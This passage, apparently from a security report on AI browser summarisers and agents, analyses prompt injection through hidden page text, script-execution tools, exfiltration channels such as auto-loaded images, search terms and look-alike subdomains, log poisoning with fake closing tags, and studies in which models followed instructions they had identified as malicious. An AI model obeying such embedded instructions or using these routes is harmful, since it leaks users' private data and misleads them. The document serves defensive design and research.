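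Extraction can also drop ordinary text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examined tools that convert office documents into text for models. Tools that read only a document's main body left out footers, footnotes and text boxes visible to a human reader. These parts often contain limits, exceptions and disclaimers, and nothing in the model's answer showed that they were missing. A browser's reader mode could lose a qualification at the edge of an article in the same way.

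A screenshot also has a security advantage, because it leaves out text that the browser never displayed. The same study found that two common extractors passed on hidden text in Word documents as ordinary content, so a false certification that no human reviewer had seen could enter a summary. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a subtler trick in which a malicious font displays one character in place of another. The extracted text then differs from the words on the screen, whereas a screenshot shows the model what the user sees.

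### Is text-only input safer?

Text-only input usually discloses less than a screenshot, particularly if it leaves out form fields and frames from other origins. It may also reduce prompt injection, depending on how the browser extracts the text.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as page metadata, comments in the code and the headers that servers send with a page. Including those hidden by styling, 87% were invisible to users and would not have appeared in a screenshot.

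Visible-text extraction would also have omitted most of them, since it ignores headers, comments and metadata. It does worse with instructions hidden in the body of the page. The researchers found 2,703 of these, of which only 281 used the ordinary styling commands that remove text from view and therefore from the browser's visible text. The rest relied on tricks such as low contrast, tiny letters or another element placed on top, and visible-text extraction would generally pass these on. (The researchers counted any contrast ratio below 4.5, a common accessibility threshold, so some of this text was probably faint rather than invisible.)

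In 5,200 trials, 13 models were asked to summarise pages with instructions embedded in them. Smaller models given plain text followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials, but compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A model can use structure to tell that a sentence came from a comment or a metadata field, and plain text removes that clue. Many of the instructions were crude attempts to disrupt web crawlers, for instance by requesting random numbers, so an attack designed for a particular summariser might succeed more often.

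*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested the effect of adding screenshots. On a test calendar site, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 9 of 104 attacks when it received a text description of the page, and for 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The difference was well within chance. Because the text already contained the attacks, the test could not measure the risk from instructions that appear only in an image.

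The stronger case for withholding screenshots is that they disclose more than text and that many existing filters cannot read them. The evidence does not support a general claim that text resists injection better than images, because the two inputs have different weaknesses. A model that receives both is exposed to instructions in either.

A browser can also get much of the benefit of a screenshot without taking one. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) used a program that checked each piece of text on a page for size, position, colour contrast and other signs of visibility, and also looked for invisible Unicode characters. A summariser could run similar checks, discard text that the user could not have seen, and keep the headings and other structure that help a model interpret what remains.

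### Narrower substitutes

A model can often receive layout as text. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), more capable models completed more web tasks when given HTML with layout information than when given a compact list of the page's elements, but some smaller models did worse with the longer input. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives an example of a single labelled text box that took more than 100 lines of HTML. A summariser needs far less detail, and headings, tables and struck-through text may be enough.

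For a chart or a scanned paragraph, the browser could send only the part of the page that the user selects. This would leave out the account menu, other frames and unrelated messages. The crop might also need no shrinking, which would rule out a resizing attack. The agent in *Probe to Act* (2026) can request a crop of one region, but it also receives screenshots of the page, so its crops add detail without protecting privacy. A crop limits disclosure only if the user chooses the region and the browser withholds the rest of the image.

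If the model needs the whole layout, browser code can cover form fields and unrelated frames before the screenshot leaves the browser. W3C's draft describes similar masking for window captures, where grey or hatching replaces areas the user can't see. Masking works best for items the browser can identify reliably, such as a password box. A bank balance or a private message is ordinary page content, so the browser may not detect that it is sensitive.

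Running text recognition on the user's device would avoid sending the picture to the model's operator. This works for scanned pages but loses the shape of a chart, and the recognised words should still be treated with the same suspicion as any other page text. If Chaikin and Sahib guessed correctly about Comet, text recognition turned nearly invisible pixels into a command.

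## Why running scripts is withheld

A screenshot gives a model more to read, whereas a tool for running scripts lets it change the page and use whatever account the user has open there. Scripts here are JavaScript programs, the kind of code that websites run in the browser.

### What a script can do in a logged-in page

When a user logs in, the site usually gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user. The browser attaches this cookie to later requests to the site, including requests from scripts in the site's pages, without checking who wrote those scripts.

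Attackers exploit this through cross-site scripting, or XSS, in which a site delivers an attacker's code as part of its own page. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, the code can then do anything that the site's own code can do. On a webmail page, for example, it could:

- read the open message and any unfinished draft
- request other messages that the user has not opened
- change the recipient in a form just before the user submits it
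- send a message as though the user had pressed the button

Sites have defences against some of this, but they work poorly against code that is already inside the page. A site can hide the session cookie from scripts, but a script doesn't need to read the cookie because the browser attaches it to the script's requests anyway. To stop cross-site request forgery, many sites also put a secret value in their forms and reject requests without it, but a script in the page can read that value. PortSwigger's *Exploiting cross-site scripting vulnerabilities*, a guide for security testers, adds that a script can create a password box and read whatever a password manager fills in.

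The same-origin policy does not stop a malicious script that the summariser runs in a page, because the script runs with the page's own origin. The policy usually confines the damage to that site, but if the site is a mailbox, the script can also put other accounts at risk, since other services send their password-reset links there.

### From one deceived answer to control of the page

With a script tool, the model writes JavaScript, the assistant's software passes it to the browser, and the browser runs it in the open page and returns the result. Developers find this useful for debugging, but it also lets anyone who controls the model's answer take control of the page.

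Ordinary XSS needs a mistake by the website, which MDN describes as accepting input an attacker could have written and including it in a page without making sure it cannot run as code. An attack through a script tool doesn't need that mistake. A site may safely display a stranger's comment as text, but if the comment leads the model to write a malicious script, the browser will still run that script. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis of Anthropic's extension by an AI security company, calls this "XSS as-a-service".

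An agent that can only click and type is also dangerous, but it works more slowly and visibly. It usually looks at the page again after each action, which gives the model another chance to notice a problem and the browser a chance to ask for confirmation. A script can carry out dozens of actions at once without changing anything on screen, and can send requests for which the page has no button. Browser code can check fairly easily whether a click would press "Send", but predicting everything a piece of JavaScript will do is much harder.

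Roesner and Kohlbrenner call script injection the most dangerous capability an agent might have. In one demonstration, a cross-origin frame contained instructions for Claude for Chrome, the only product in their tests that ran its own scripts. After the user confirmed, the extension used JavaScript to add the words "Summary Done!" to the page around the frame. The same-origin policy would have stopped the frame from making that change itself. The researchers had no working prompt injection and needed the user's confirmation, so their demonstration shows what a deceived agent could do but not how easy it is to deceive one. In December 2025, Zenity Labs reported to Anthropic that a request to summarise recent emails had ended with an attacker's code running in the logged-in mailbox. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" the following month.

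The model doesn't need to write code to summarise a page. The browser or extension can extract the text with code its developers wrote in advance, and that code stays the same whatever the page contains.

### How browsers grant the power

Extensions normally run code in web pages through content scripts, which the browser injects into the page. Google's *Content scripts* explains that to inject one on demand, an extension needs permission for that site or the temporary activeTab permission. The script can then read and change the document.

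Chrome runs a content script in an "isolated world", with its own variables and functions. In Google's example, the page and the extension each store a different greeting under the same variable name and attach it to the same button. Clicking the button displays both greetings, because neither script can overwrite the other's variable. Isolation protects the extension's code from interference by the page, but both scripts share the same document, so the extension can still read the user's messages and fill in forms. An extension can also choose to run code in the page's "main world", where it shares variables with the site's own scripts.

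Chrome also restricts where the code comes from. Isolated worlds have a Content Security Policy, a set of rules about which code may run. The policy blocks scripts loaded from other sites and `eval()`, a function that runs a string of text as code. Google recommends reading data with `JSON.parse()`, which accepts only data and won't execute code hidden in the string. An extension that follows these rules can receive a model's answer without accidentally running it as code.

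Google's rules for its extension store also give a reason to withhold script execution. *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, which covers extensions in Chrome's current format, requires that reviewers be able to work out what an extension does from the code its developer submits. An extension may fetch data from a server but not logic, and may not get around this by including an interpreter for complex remote commands. Code that a model writes on a company's servers seems to count as remote logic under this rule. Google allows remote logic through only two interfaces, one for user scripts and one for debugging.

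User scripts are small programs that people use to customise websites. Google's *browser.userScripts* says that an extension needs a special permission to run them, as well as permission for the site, and that the user must turn on a switch. Until Chrome 138, that switch was developer mode, which covered every extension. Google's *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing* explains that once developer mode was on, any new extension that requested the permission could automatically run user scripts, and the user might not have realised. Each extension now has its own switch. By default, user scripts are also exempt from the page's Content Security Policy, so a site cannot rely on that policy to block them.

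The debugging interface gives an extension the tools that web developers use to inspect pages. According to Google's *chrome.debugger*, an extension attached to a tab can debug JavaScript, change the document and monitor network traffic. It can also attach to cross-origin frames, but it must attach separately to those that run in their own processes. Chrome withholds parts of the debugging protocol for security, but Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* confirms that an extension can still use the interface to execute JavaScript.

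Debugging tools can expose information even without running a script. Zenity Labs found that Claude in Chrome had a tool that listed a tab's network requests. The list left out headers and contents, but web addresses alone can contain access tokens and private identifiers.

Programs outside the browser can connect to it through remote debugging. Google's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* reports that more attackers are using remote debugging to extract cookies, so since version 136 Chrome has ignored the relevant startup switches for the user's default profile, which holds their normal browsing data. AI agents can now connect another way. According to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, users enable remote debugging in the running browser and click "Allow" when Chrome asks about the session. In Firefox, remote debugging starts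 only with a command-line flag, according to Mozilla's *Security aspects of the Remote Agent*.

All of these permissions rely on the user to decide whether to trust an extension or program. Once the user grants a permission, the browser cannot distinguish a script the model wrote to help the user from one that a deceptive web page led it to write.

### An optional flag in Mozilla's developer tool

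Mozilla's firefox-devtools-mcp project leaves out the tool for running scripts unless someone requests it. The project connects AI assistants to Firefox through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to outside tools. Mozilla's *Firefox DevTools MCP for AI Agent Testing* describes using the project for testing and debugging, with functions that include navigating, simulating user input and inspecting the document.

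Mozilla's *Security* page for the project lists script evaluation among its "risky flags". The assistant can run JavaScript in pages only if the user starts the tool with `--enable-script`. Mozilla warns that an attacker who compromises the assistant through prompt injection could use scripts to steal page data, alter the document or reach browser functions available to websites. Glama's *Future Features*, a copy of an early planning document from the project, shows that the developers had already finished the script tool but disabled it while they considered its security.

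A second flag, `--enable-privileged-context`, is far more dangerous. Together with a separate environment setting, it lets the agent run code in the part of Firefox that controls the browser, outside the sandbox for web content. Mozilla says this access can extend to actions on the operating system and recommends it only in fully isolated environments.

Without the script flag, the agent can't run scripts, but it can still click and type, so Mozilla also advises running it in a separate browser profile with no sensitive data. If the user connects it to their everyday Firefox, it can access their cookies, saved passwords and active sessions. Mozilla adds that Claude's process sandbox does not cover the connecting program, which runs with the user's full privileges.

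Chrome's equivalent project, by contrast, included script evaluation, at least at its launch. Osmani's *Give your AI eyes* lists it among the project's tools, alongside clicking and form filling. Both projects are for developers, who often need to run scripts, and neither is a model for a summarise button.

### Reading a page without injecting code

An extension usually has to inject code into a page to read it, and the permission that lets it read the page also lets it change the page. According to Zenity Labs, content scripts in Claude in Chrome extract page content and also click and fill in forms. A summarising extension could use the same permission only to read, but users would have to trust its developer to keep to that, including in later updates.

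A browser can take the text directly from its rendering engine, the part that builds and draws the page, which is where Chrome's structured tree comes from. The browser's developers can write a function that returns text but cannot change the document, so summarising a page doesn't require permission to run scripts.

Content scripts also give the page a possible route into the extension. Both share the document, so a page can send a message that the content script forwards to the extension's more privileged code. Google documents this as a feature, but the extension's developer must treat every such message as potentially hostile. Text from the rendering engine is just as untrustworthy, but the browser can collect it without opening a two-way channel to the site's scripts.

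An extension can be as safe as a summariser built into the browser, as far as the model's access is concerned. If the extension sends the model only text and displays only text, a deceived model cannot use the extension's scripting permission. The extra risk comes from a flaw in the extension's own code, or from a developer later connecting the model to more of that code, a mistake browser makers can also make.

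### Chromium's rules for models

Reading from inside the browser has a danger of its own, since the browser's code has more privilege than any extension and a bug in it can do more harm. Chromium has a general rule for this situation. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

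An "unsafe" language here is one, such as C or C++, in which a programming error can let a program read or write the wrong part of its memory. An attacker can sometimes exploit such an error to run their own code. Languages such as Rust and JavaScript prevent most of these errors. The Chromium project cites an estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that about 70% of the vulnerabilities addressed by security updates each year involve memory safety. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public bugs with the highest severity rating were obviously due to memory corruption.

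Almost everything on the web is untrustworthy input, so Chromium's developers usually have to write the code that handles it in a safe language or run that code in a sandbox with few privileges. They can also simplify the input first. For example, the PNG image format is complicated and has caused memory bugs. Chromium can decode a PNG in a sandboxed process and pass the result to the main browser as a plain grid of pixels, which is much easier to handle safely. The developers admit that some older Chromium code still breaks the rule.

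In *Chromium Docs*, Willison dates the rule to 2019. He compares it to his "lethal trifecta" for AI agents, which is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* applies the rule to AI. The software that runs a model is typically written in memory-unsafe languages and may include code for opening complex files, though developers tend to think of a model as mathematics. Chromium therefore requires developers to sandbox any model that processes complex untrusted data, and says they should supply the data in safe types (simple, well-defined formats such as a plain grid of pixels).

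Chromium's guidelines make an exception for models that only split text into tokens and generate output, such as text-only summarisers, and do not count this as complex processing. Images, audio and video do count, because decoding them takes complicated code. Withholding screenshots therefore removes one source of memory bugs as well as benefiting privacy. Chromium still recommends a tight sandbox and limits on input and output size for models exposed to untrustworthy input.

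Chromium also requires developers to separate a model's sessions, because a browser may use one large model for many features. Chromium expects that side channels, meaning indirect clues such as timing, could reveal something about earlier inputs. Without separate sessions, a summary of a private document might leave traces that a website could detect through a later request.

The most important rule for prompt injection is that developers "must" assume an attacker who can control any input to a model can control all of its output (Chromium). One hostile comment under an article therefore makes the entire summary untrustworthy, including the sentences about the article itself. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Many injections fail, but developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed, and Google (2026) says in its advice for agent developers that nobody can guarantee safety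 inside the model itself.

A model therefore cannot clean its own input. A developer might ask one model to remove suspicious instructions from a page before passing it to a second, but the attacker can write instructions for the first model too. Chromium says that models cannot be used to sanitise data. A filtering model may still reduce the number of successful attacks, but the software that receives its output needs the same safeguards as before.

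Chromium lets developers either parse a model's output in a sandboxed process or limit it to safe types. A model that rates something might return only a list of numbers, which is a safe type. A summariser has to return words, so its safety depends largely on what the browser does with them.

### When a summary becomes code

HTML, the language of web pages, uses the same characters for text and for commands, and an angle bracket marks the start of a command. Software that displays a summary has to tell the browser which of the two it is supplying. Suppose a model returns this:

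```
Alice likes <em>cats</em>.<img src="x" onerror="alert('hello')">
```

The first tag puts "cats" in italics. The second asks for an image that doesn't exist, with a piece of JavaScript to run when the image fails to load. This code only opens a box containing the word "hello". The result depends on how the software inserts the string:

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plain text (`textContent`) | The user sees the whole string, with its tags and brackets, and no code runs |
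| HTML (`innerHTML`) | The user sees "Alice likes *cats*." and a box that says "hello", because the code has run |
| Sanitised HTML | The user sees "Alice likes *cats*." and no code runs |

A sanitiser removes the parts of HTML that could do harm and keeps the rest. Google's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* shows why a developer might prefer this to plain text, which is safe but loses formatting such as italics. A sanitiser may remove the script from an image tag but keep the tag itself, so the browser could still request the image. A later section covers the separate problems that images and links raise.

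Summariser prompts often specify formatting, such as headers and bullet points in Firefox's case. Models usually supply it in Markdown, which marks a heading with a hash sign and a list item with an asterisk. Many programs that convert Markdown to HTML also accept raw HTML and pass it through unchanged. Google's *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) warns developers about this and tells them to treat a model's output as they would content from a stranger.

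Models produce their answers in small pieces, which most assistants display as they arrive. A dangerous tag may be split across two pieces that each look harmless alone. Google therefore advises developers to check all the text received so far whenever a new piece arrives, and to stop displaying the answer if the sanitiser removes anything. Its newer guidance repeats the advice to treat all LLM output as untrusted and recommends the sanitiser built into some browsers.

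The consequences depend on where the summary appears. If a website displays a summary from the Summarizer API unsafely, the injected code runs with that website's powers, which is ordinary XSS. Firefox's chatbot sidebar displays the provider's site, so a similar mistake there would expose the user's account with the provider. A panel built into the browser may have much greater powers, as with the Gemini panel that a later section examines.

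Firefox has had a comparable bug outside AI. *Hardening Firefox against Injection Attacks* (Braun, Kerschbaumer and Ritter, 2020) explains that Firefox's own interface uses HTML and JavaScript, and that its scripts run with system privileges. In CVE-2018-5124, Firefox reused text and markup from a web application in a permission prompt, so an attacker could make the prompt run a script with the browser's privileges. This could lead to a full compromise of the system. The bug was comparatively easy to exploit because, unlike many memory bugs, it behaved the same way every time. A memory-safe language would not have prevented it, because the browser was correctly following an instruction to display HTML.

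Mozilla responded with restrictions that apply even if a developer makes the same mistake again. It gave Firefox's built-in pages a Content Security Policy that permits only scripts shipped with the browser, which would block the "hello" code above. Braun and colleagues also describe how Mozilla removed every use of `eval()` from privileged code and stopped remote web pages from loading in the browser's main process.

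These restrictions stop injected scripts, but a summary inserted as HTML could still include a convincing password box or a fake browser warning. A summariser can avoid this by allowing only a few kinds of formatting, such as headings, lists and emphasis, and displaying everything else as plain text.

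## Why summarising is lower risk than acting

A web page can still deceive a summariser that has no screenshots, scripts or clicks, but all the model can then do is write. Two attacks by Brave show how much this limits the damage. Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla cloud service through which AI agents use the web, to summarise a page. Invisible text on the page led the agent to open an attacker's form, fill it with the conversation so far and submit it. In the second attack, instructions in a local document made Cotypist, an autocomplete program for the Mac, suggest inaccurate text and the user's own credentials. Cotypist could not act by itself, and its suggestions had no effect until the user pressed a key to accept them. (Mozilla confirmed a fix for Tabstack on 1 June 2026.)

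Restricting a summariser limits what an attacker can do by deceiving it, even if it is no harder to deceive. Suppose the same model reads the same hostile page in two products, one that can only write text and one that can also click, type and navigate. An attacker who can get a false answer from the first can get one from the second too, but the second can also send messages, change settings or spend money. Its worst case is therefore at least as bad, however well the model resists prompt injection.

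### Three ingredients of data theft

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that data theft needs three things: untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, private data that the attacker wants, and a channel for sending that data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails.

The same summariser can be safe from data theft on one page and vulnerable on another. This kind of theft requires untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. A text-only summariser reading a public news article has only the untrusted content. When it reads an inbox, it has private data too, and the content is still untrusted because anyone can send a message. If the browser automatically loads images in the summary, there is also a way to send data out, because the model can put a line from an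 email into an image's address.

A single tool can also provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public comments, which an attacker might have written, open the user's private projects, and publish proposed changes.

Willison lists data-theft attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that carried data out. This leaves the model as easy to deceive as before but stops the attacker from collecting anything, though it is difficult to find every channel.

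Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out malicious instructions, although filtering would be more convenient. He notes that blocking 95% of attacks is a poor result in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until one works. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes stronger evidence from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their attempts. The original reports for most of the defences gave attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and human contestants defeated all of them.

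### The Rule of Two

Theft is only one kind of harm. An agent that deletes a user's files or posts under their name may not send any private data to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by widening the third ingredient. It advises that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

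- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, an account or an order. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent needs at least some supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Removing any one of the three properties blocks the attack. The assistant could process only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

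A text-only summariser satisfies the rule even when summarising an inbox, because it lacks the third property. If its maker adds a web search tool, it still satisfies the rule when summarising a public article, but not when summarising an inbox. Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session if the switch blocks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal documents.

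The rule accepts any two of the properties together, but one pair can still cause harm. An agent that reads hostile pages and can submit forms could post an attacker's spam on other people's sites even without access to sensitive data or systems, although Meta says an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent without that access. The rule also does not cover false statements in the agent's answer, which Meta classes as a "lower consequence" outcome. False statements are the main risk of a text-only summariser, so one that satisfies the rule may still produce inaccurate summaries.

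### Four data flows

Trail of Bits offers a more detailed way to compare products. It divides the risks into four flows of data, each of which crosses a boundary between the chat, the websites a user visits and the outside network:

- **Content entering the chat** (INJECTION). A page, PDF or search result adds text that an attacker may have written.
- **Private data entering the chat** (CTX_IN). The assistant reads an account or the user's browsing history, and may pass what it finds to the company that runs the model.
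- **Chat data changing websites** (REV_CTX_IN). The assistant uses something from the chat to log in to a site, for example, or to add an entry to the browsing history.
- **Chat data leaving** (CTX_OUT). The assistant makes an outside request that an attacker can observe.

The first flow alone can put false information in an answer. Combined with the fourth, it can leak the conversation, which may or may not be sensitive. Adding the second lets an attacker take data from the user's accounts. These three flows correspond to Willison's three ingredients.

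The remaining flow allows attacks that his list misses. In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a request to summarise a page made the agent open a login link, which silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The attack didn't need any private data to enter or leave the chat. The user might later type something private into the account, believing it was their own.

Three product designs compare as follows:

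| Flow | Text-only summariser | Summariser with web search | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content entering the chat | From the open page | From the open page and search results | From any page it opens |
| Private data entering the chat | If the open page is private | If the open page is private or the search results are personalised | From any account it can reach |
| Chat data changing websites | No | Usually no, though searches may enter the browsing history | Yes |
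| Chat data leaving | Only if the displayed summary provides a route, such as an image or link | Yes, in search terms | Yes |

Search tools, in the middle column, can send data out as well as fetch it, a risk that is easy to underestimate. Trail of Bits researchers had an agent combine stolen data with very unusual search terms, which an attacker can monitor through Google Search Console, a service that shows site owners the searches in which their pages appear. Search results can also give the agent private data. When an agent looked for nearby restaurants, the results revealed the user's approximate location.

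Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites did not reliably stop leaks either. The researchers made up addresses such as "leaked-data.wikipedia.org", which seem to belong to an approved site. The browser must look up the address before connecting, and if the lookup is unencrypted, someone watching the network can read the data in the address.

Trail of Bits found these flaws in several AI browsers but does not name the browsers, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The attacks show what each flow makes possible, but not which available products are vulnerable.

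### Deception rate and consequence

How often a page deceives a model and how much harm follows are separate quantities. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

*expected loss per hostile page = deception rate × share of deceptions that cause harm × average loss*

In a hypothetical example, a summariser and an agent each read 1,000 hostile pages, and four times as many attacks succeed against the summariser as against the agent.

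| Invented example | Text-only summariser | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deception rate | 20% (200 pages) | 5% (50 pages) |
| Share of deceptions that cause harm | 5% (10 users) | 30% (15 users) |
| Average loss per harmed user | $200 | $2,000 |
| Total loss | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss per hostile page | $2 | $30 |

The summariser causes one-fifteenth of the loss. Most of its deceptions cause no harm because the user notices the error, ignores it or has no reason to act on it. The agent's deceptions are rarer, but more of them end in harm, and the loss from each is larger.

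Different assumptions could reverse the result. If false summaries sent the ten harmed users to a convincing fake of their bank's website, and each lost $3,000, the two products would cause equal losses. Losses would also be equal if people used the summariser on 15 times as many hostile pages. People may well use a summariser more, because it needs only one click and works on almost any page.

Experiments support the distinction, although they measure successful attacks rather than financial losses. *ANGLER* (2026) recorded separately whether an agent engaged with malicious content and whether the attack achieved its goal. Agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but only 17.1% of the attacks succeeded. For content meant to distract the agent, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. An agent may abandon a malicious task partway through, whereas an attack that only needs a false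 summary requires no further steps once the summary is written.

*BrowseSafe++* compared attacks that aimed only to change an agent's answer with attacks that aimed to change something in a web application. For each of 1,024 tasks, an automated attacker had up to 64 attempts and could revise its instructions after each failure. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded on 41% of the answer-only tasks and 8% of those that required changing the application. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. The gap was much smaller for some models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, for which both rates were at least 90%.

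All seven systems in that test were agents, so the answer-only figures are a rough guide to how often a text-only summariser would fail. They suggest that changing what a model writes is easier than making it act, so a summariser may have the higher deception rate, as in the invented example. But the results for DeepSeek and Kimi show that designers cannot rely on a model to refuse harmful actions, whereas a summariser with no interface for actions cannot take them.

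The results also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. Before any revision, the instructions in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. A test that uses fixed instructions can make a model look far safer than it would be against an attacker who keeps revising them.

Summarising may be especially easy to corrupt, because the model has to decide what matters, what to leave out and how certain to sound. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that analyse security logs, which companies check for signs of a break-in. Summarising was considerably more vulnerable than classifying. In one attack, the log contained a fake closing tag followed by a statement that the activity was harmless. Without strong defences, 96% of the resulting summaries left out the real attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. None used the label "benign", so a filter looking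 for that word would have missed them all. Restricting the output format reduced the attack's success rate to 38%.

### The 73% figure for summarisation

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) seems to contradict the lower-risk claim. It reports attack success rates of 73% for page summarisation and 71% for answering questions about a page. Fuzzing means looking for flaws by trying many varied inputs. In Cohen's system, a language model writes a hostile page, the browser opens it for an AI assistant, and the result helps the model write the next page.

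The two headline figures appear in the abstract and introduction, but the paper has no table of results supporting them. It does not report how many trials they represent or which products produced them. Cohen later compares browser features by analysing their design, and gives ratings such as "very high" instead of measured rates.

The paper also says that commercial AI browsers and extensions failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round of attacks. The table with those figures does not name the products, and Cohen describes its contents as "illustrative" and "projected".

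The system described in detail was an in-house simulation of a browser assistant. It received the page's text, including the hidden parts, and could click links and scroll. Attacks written by LLaMA 3.1 succeeded 5 times in 100 attempts, those by LLaMA 3.3 succeeded 8 times, and those by an unnamed "advanced" model succeeded 15 times. Cohen presents these figures, too, as example data and warns that the results do not reflect the security of any particular product.

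An attack counted as successful if the assistant took a forbidden action, typically clicking a hidden link. A text-only summariser cannot click, so every attack on it would have failed by this measure, even if its summaries contained many false statements. Cohen acknowledges that detecting manipulated output would need a different method. The study therefore does not measure how often web pages corrupt summaries.

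Even if the 73% figure were reliable, it would not contradict the lower-risk claim, because a deception rate does not show what happened after the deception. Cohen's concerns about summarisers are still reasonable, since summarisers take in a whole page at once and users may trust the summary more than the page. One safeguard he lists is running summarisation in isolation, without access to sensitive browser data, which the lower-risk argument also supports.

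### What attackers put on real websites

The estimate of expected loss counts only hostile pages, so the overall risk also depends on how often users encounter one. Khodayari and colleagues provide the best available figures. In their sample of 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 9,676 pages contained instructions aimed at AI systems, or about one in 124,000. These pages came from only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts.

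The true figure is probably higher. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they could miss instructions that were disguised or written in other languages. They also could not find instructions in images, or on pages that show different content to AI agents. Common Crawl includes little content that requires a login, so it leaves out most private accounts and much of social media.

The instructions had various aims, and some had more than one. The first two columns below come from the study. The third is an assessment of what would happen if a text-only summariser obeyed them.

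| Aim | Instructions found | Likely effect on a text-only summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | A useless summary |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | A refusal or an incomplete summary |
| Identify AI bots, for instance by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | A stray word in the summary, which the site never receives |
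| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Depends on the instruction |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | A biased summary |
| Steal data | 13 | A summary containing the data, but no theft without an outward channel |

Withholding powers from a summariser therefore does little to protect against the most common instructions, which already work through text. These instructions are mostly a nuisance, though some of the promotional ones are more serious. Withholding powers protects much more against data theft, which is rare on public pages but could do far more harm. Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft targeted only the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives its model.

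Website operators had written about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users, for example in comments. People can plant instructions in someone else's site, but few of the cases on the public web are of this kind. Among the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

Models rarely followed these instructions in the researchers' summarisation tests, doing so in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). In six cases, a model correctly identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. The advantage of structured input in these tests may be partly misleading, because about a fifth of trials with HTML and a quarter of those with the complete server response ended in an error. The pages were often too long for the model to process. Under 1% of trials with plain text ended in an error.

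Google found a similar pattern in a search of Common Crawl that it published in April 2026. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away. Some were meant to help, such as a request that summaries include certain context. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods security researchers had published. But between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious instructions rose by 32%. Google expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

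### Where the argument fails

The argument that summarising is lower risk is weaker when the summariser reads private pages. An email, a shared document or a direct message can contain both an attacker's instructions and information the attacker wants. The only thing preventing theft is then that the summariser has no way to send data out, and a single automatically loaded image can provide one. The user can also leak the information by pasting the summary into a message or a public document without noticing what the model added.

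An attacker can also do harm on a private page without learning anything from it. A hostile email could make the summary of an inbox leave out a fraud warning from the user's bank. No data would leave the browser, but a user who relied on the summary might never open the warning.

Memory causes a different problem because Meta's rule applies to a single session and assumes that a new one starts afresh. If an assistant saves information from one chat for use in the next, an instruction from today's page could affect next week's summary of another site. Private data could carry over in the same way, so a summariser that appears to have only one dangerous property may have two.

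A tool that saves memories also changes state, even if it cannot click or type. A full agent that later uses those memories may act on text that a restricted summariser collected. Three of the seven products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested drew on earlier chats. Comparing summarising with acting therefore has to cover what a product stores between chats as well as the tools it offers during one.

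Finally, **users act on what they read**. A summary can contain a recommendation to visit a malicious site or a false claim that a payment is overdue, even if the model cannot visit sites or send money itself. The user decides whether to believe the summary, but this protects them only if they have a reason to be suspicious. People often ask for a summary to avoid reading the page, so they may not see the text that would reveal the error.

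The harm from a false summary also depends on who reads it. A false sentence about a film may waste someone's evening. In the security-log experiment, the models could only write summaries, but an analyst who believed them might have left an intruder inside a company's network.

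## When only the summary is corrupted

A hostile page can influence what a summariser writes even if the summariser has no tools. The summary may leave out a warning, repeat a false claim, promote a product, or end with a fake alert and a link. The user reads the summary in the assistant's window and in its usual style, so it can seem more trustworthy than the page it came from.

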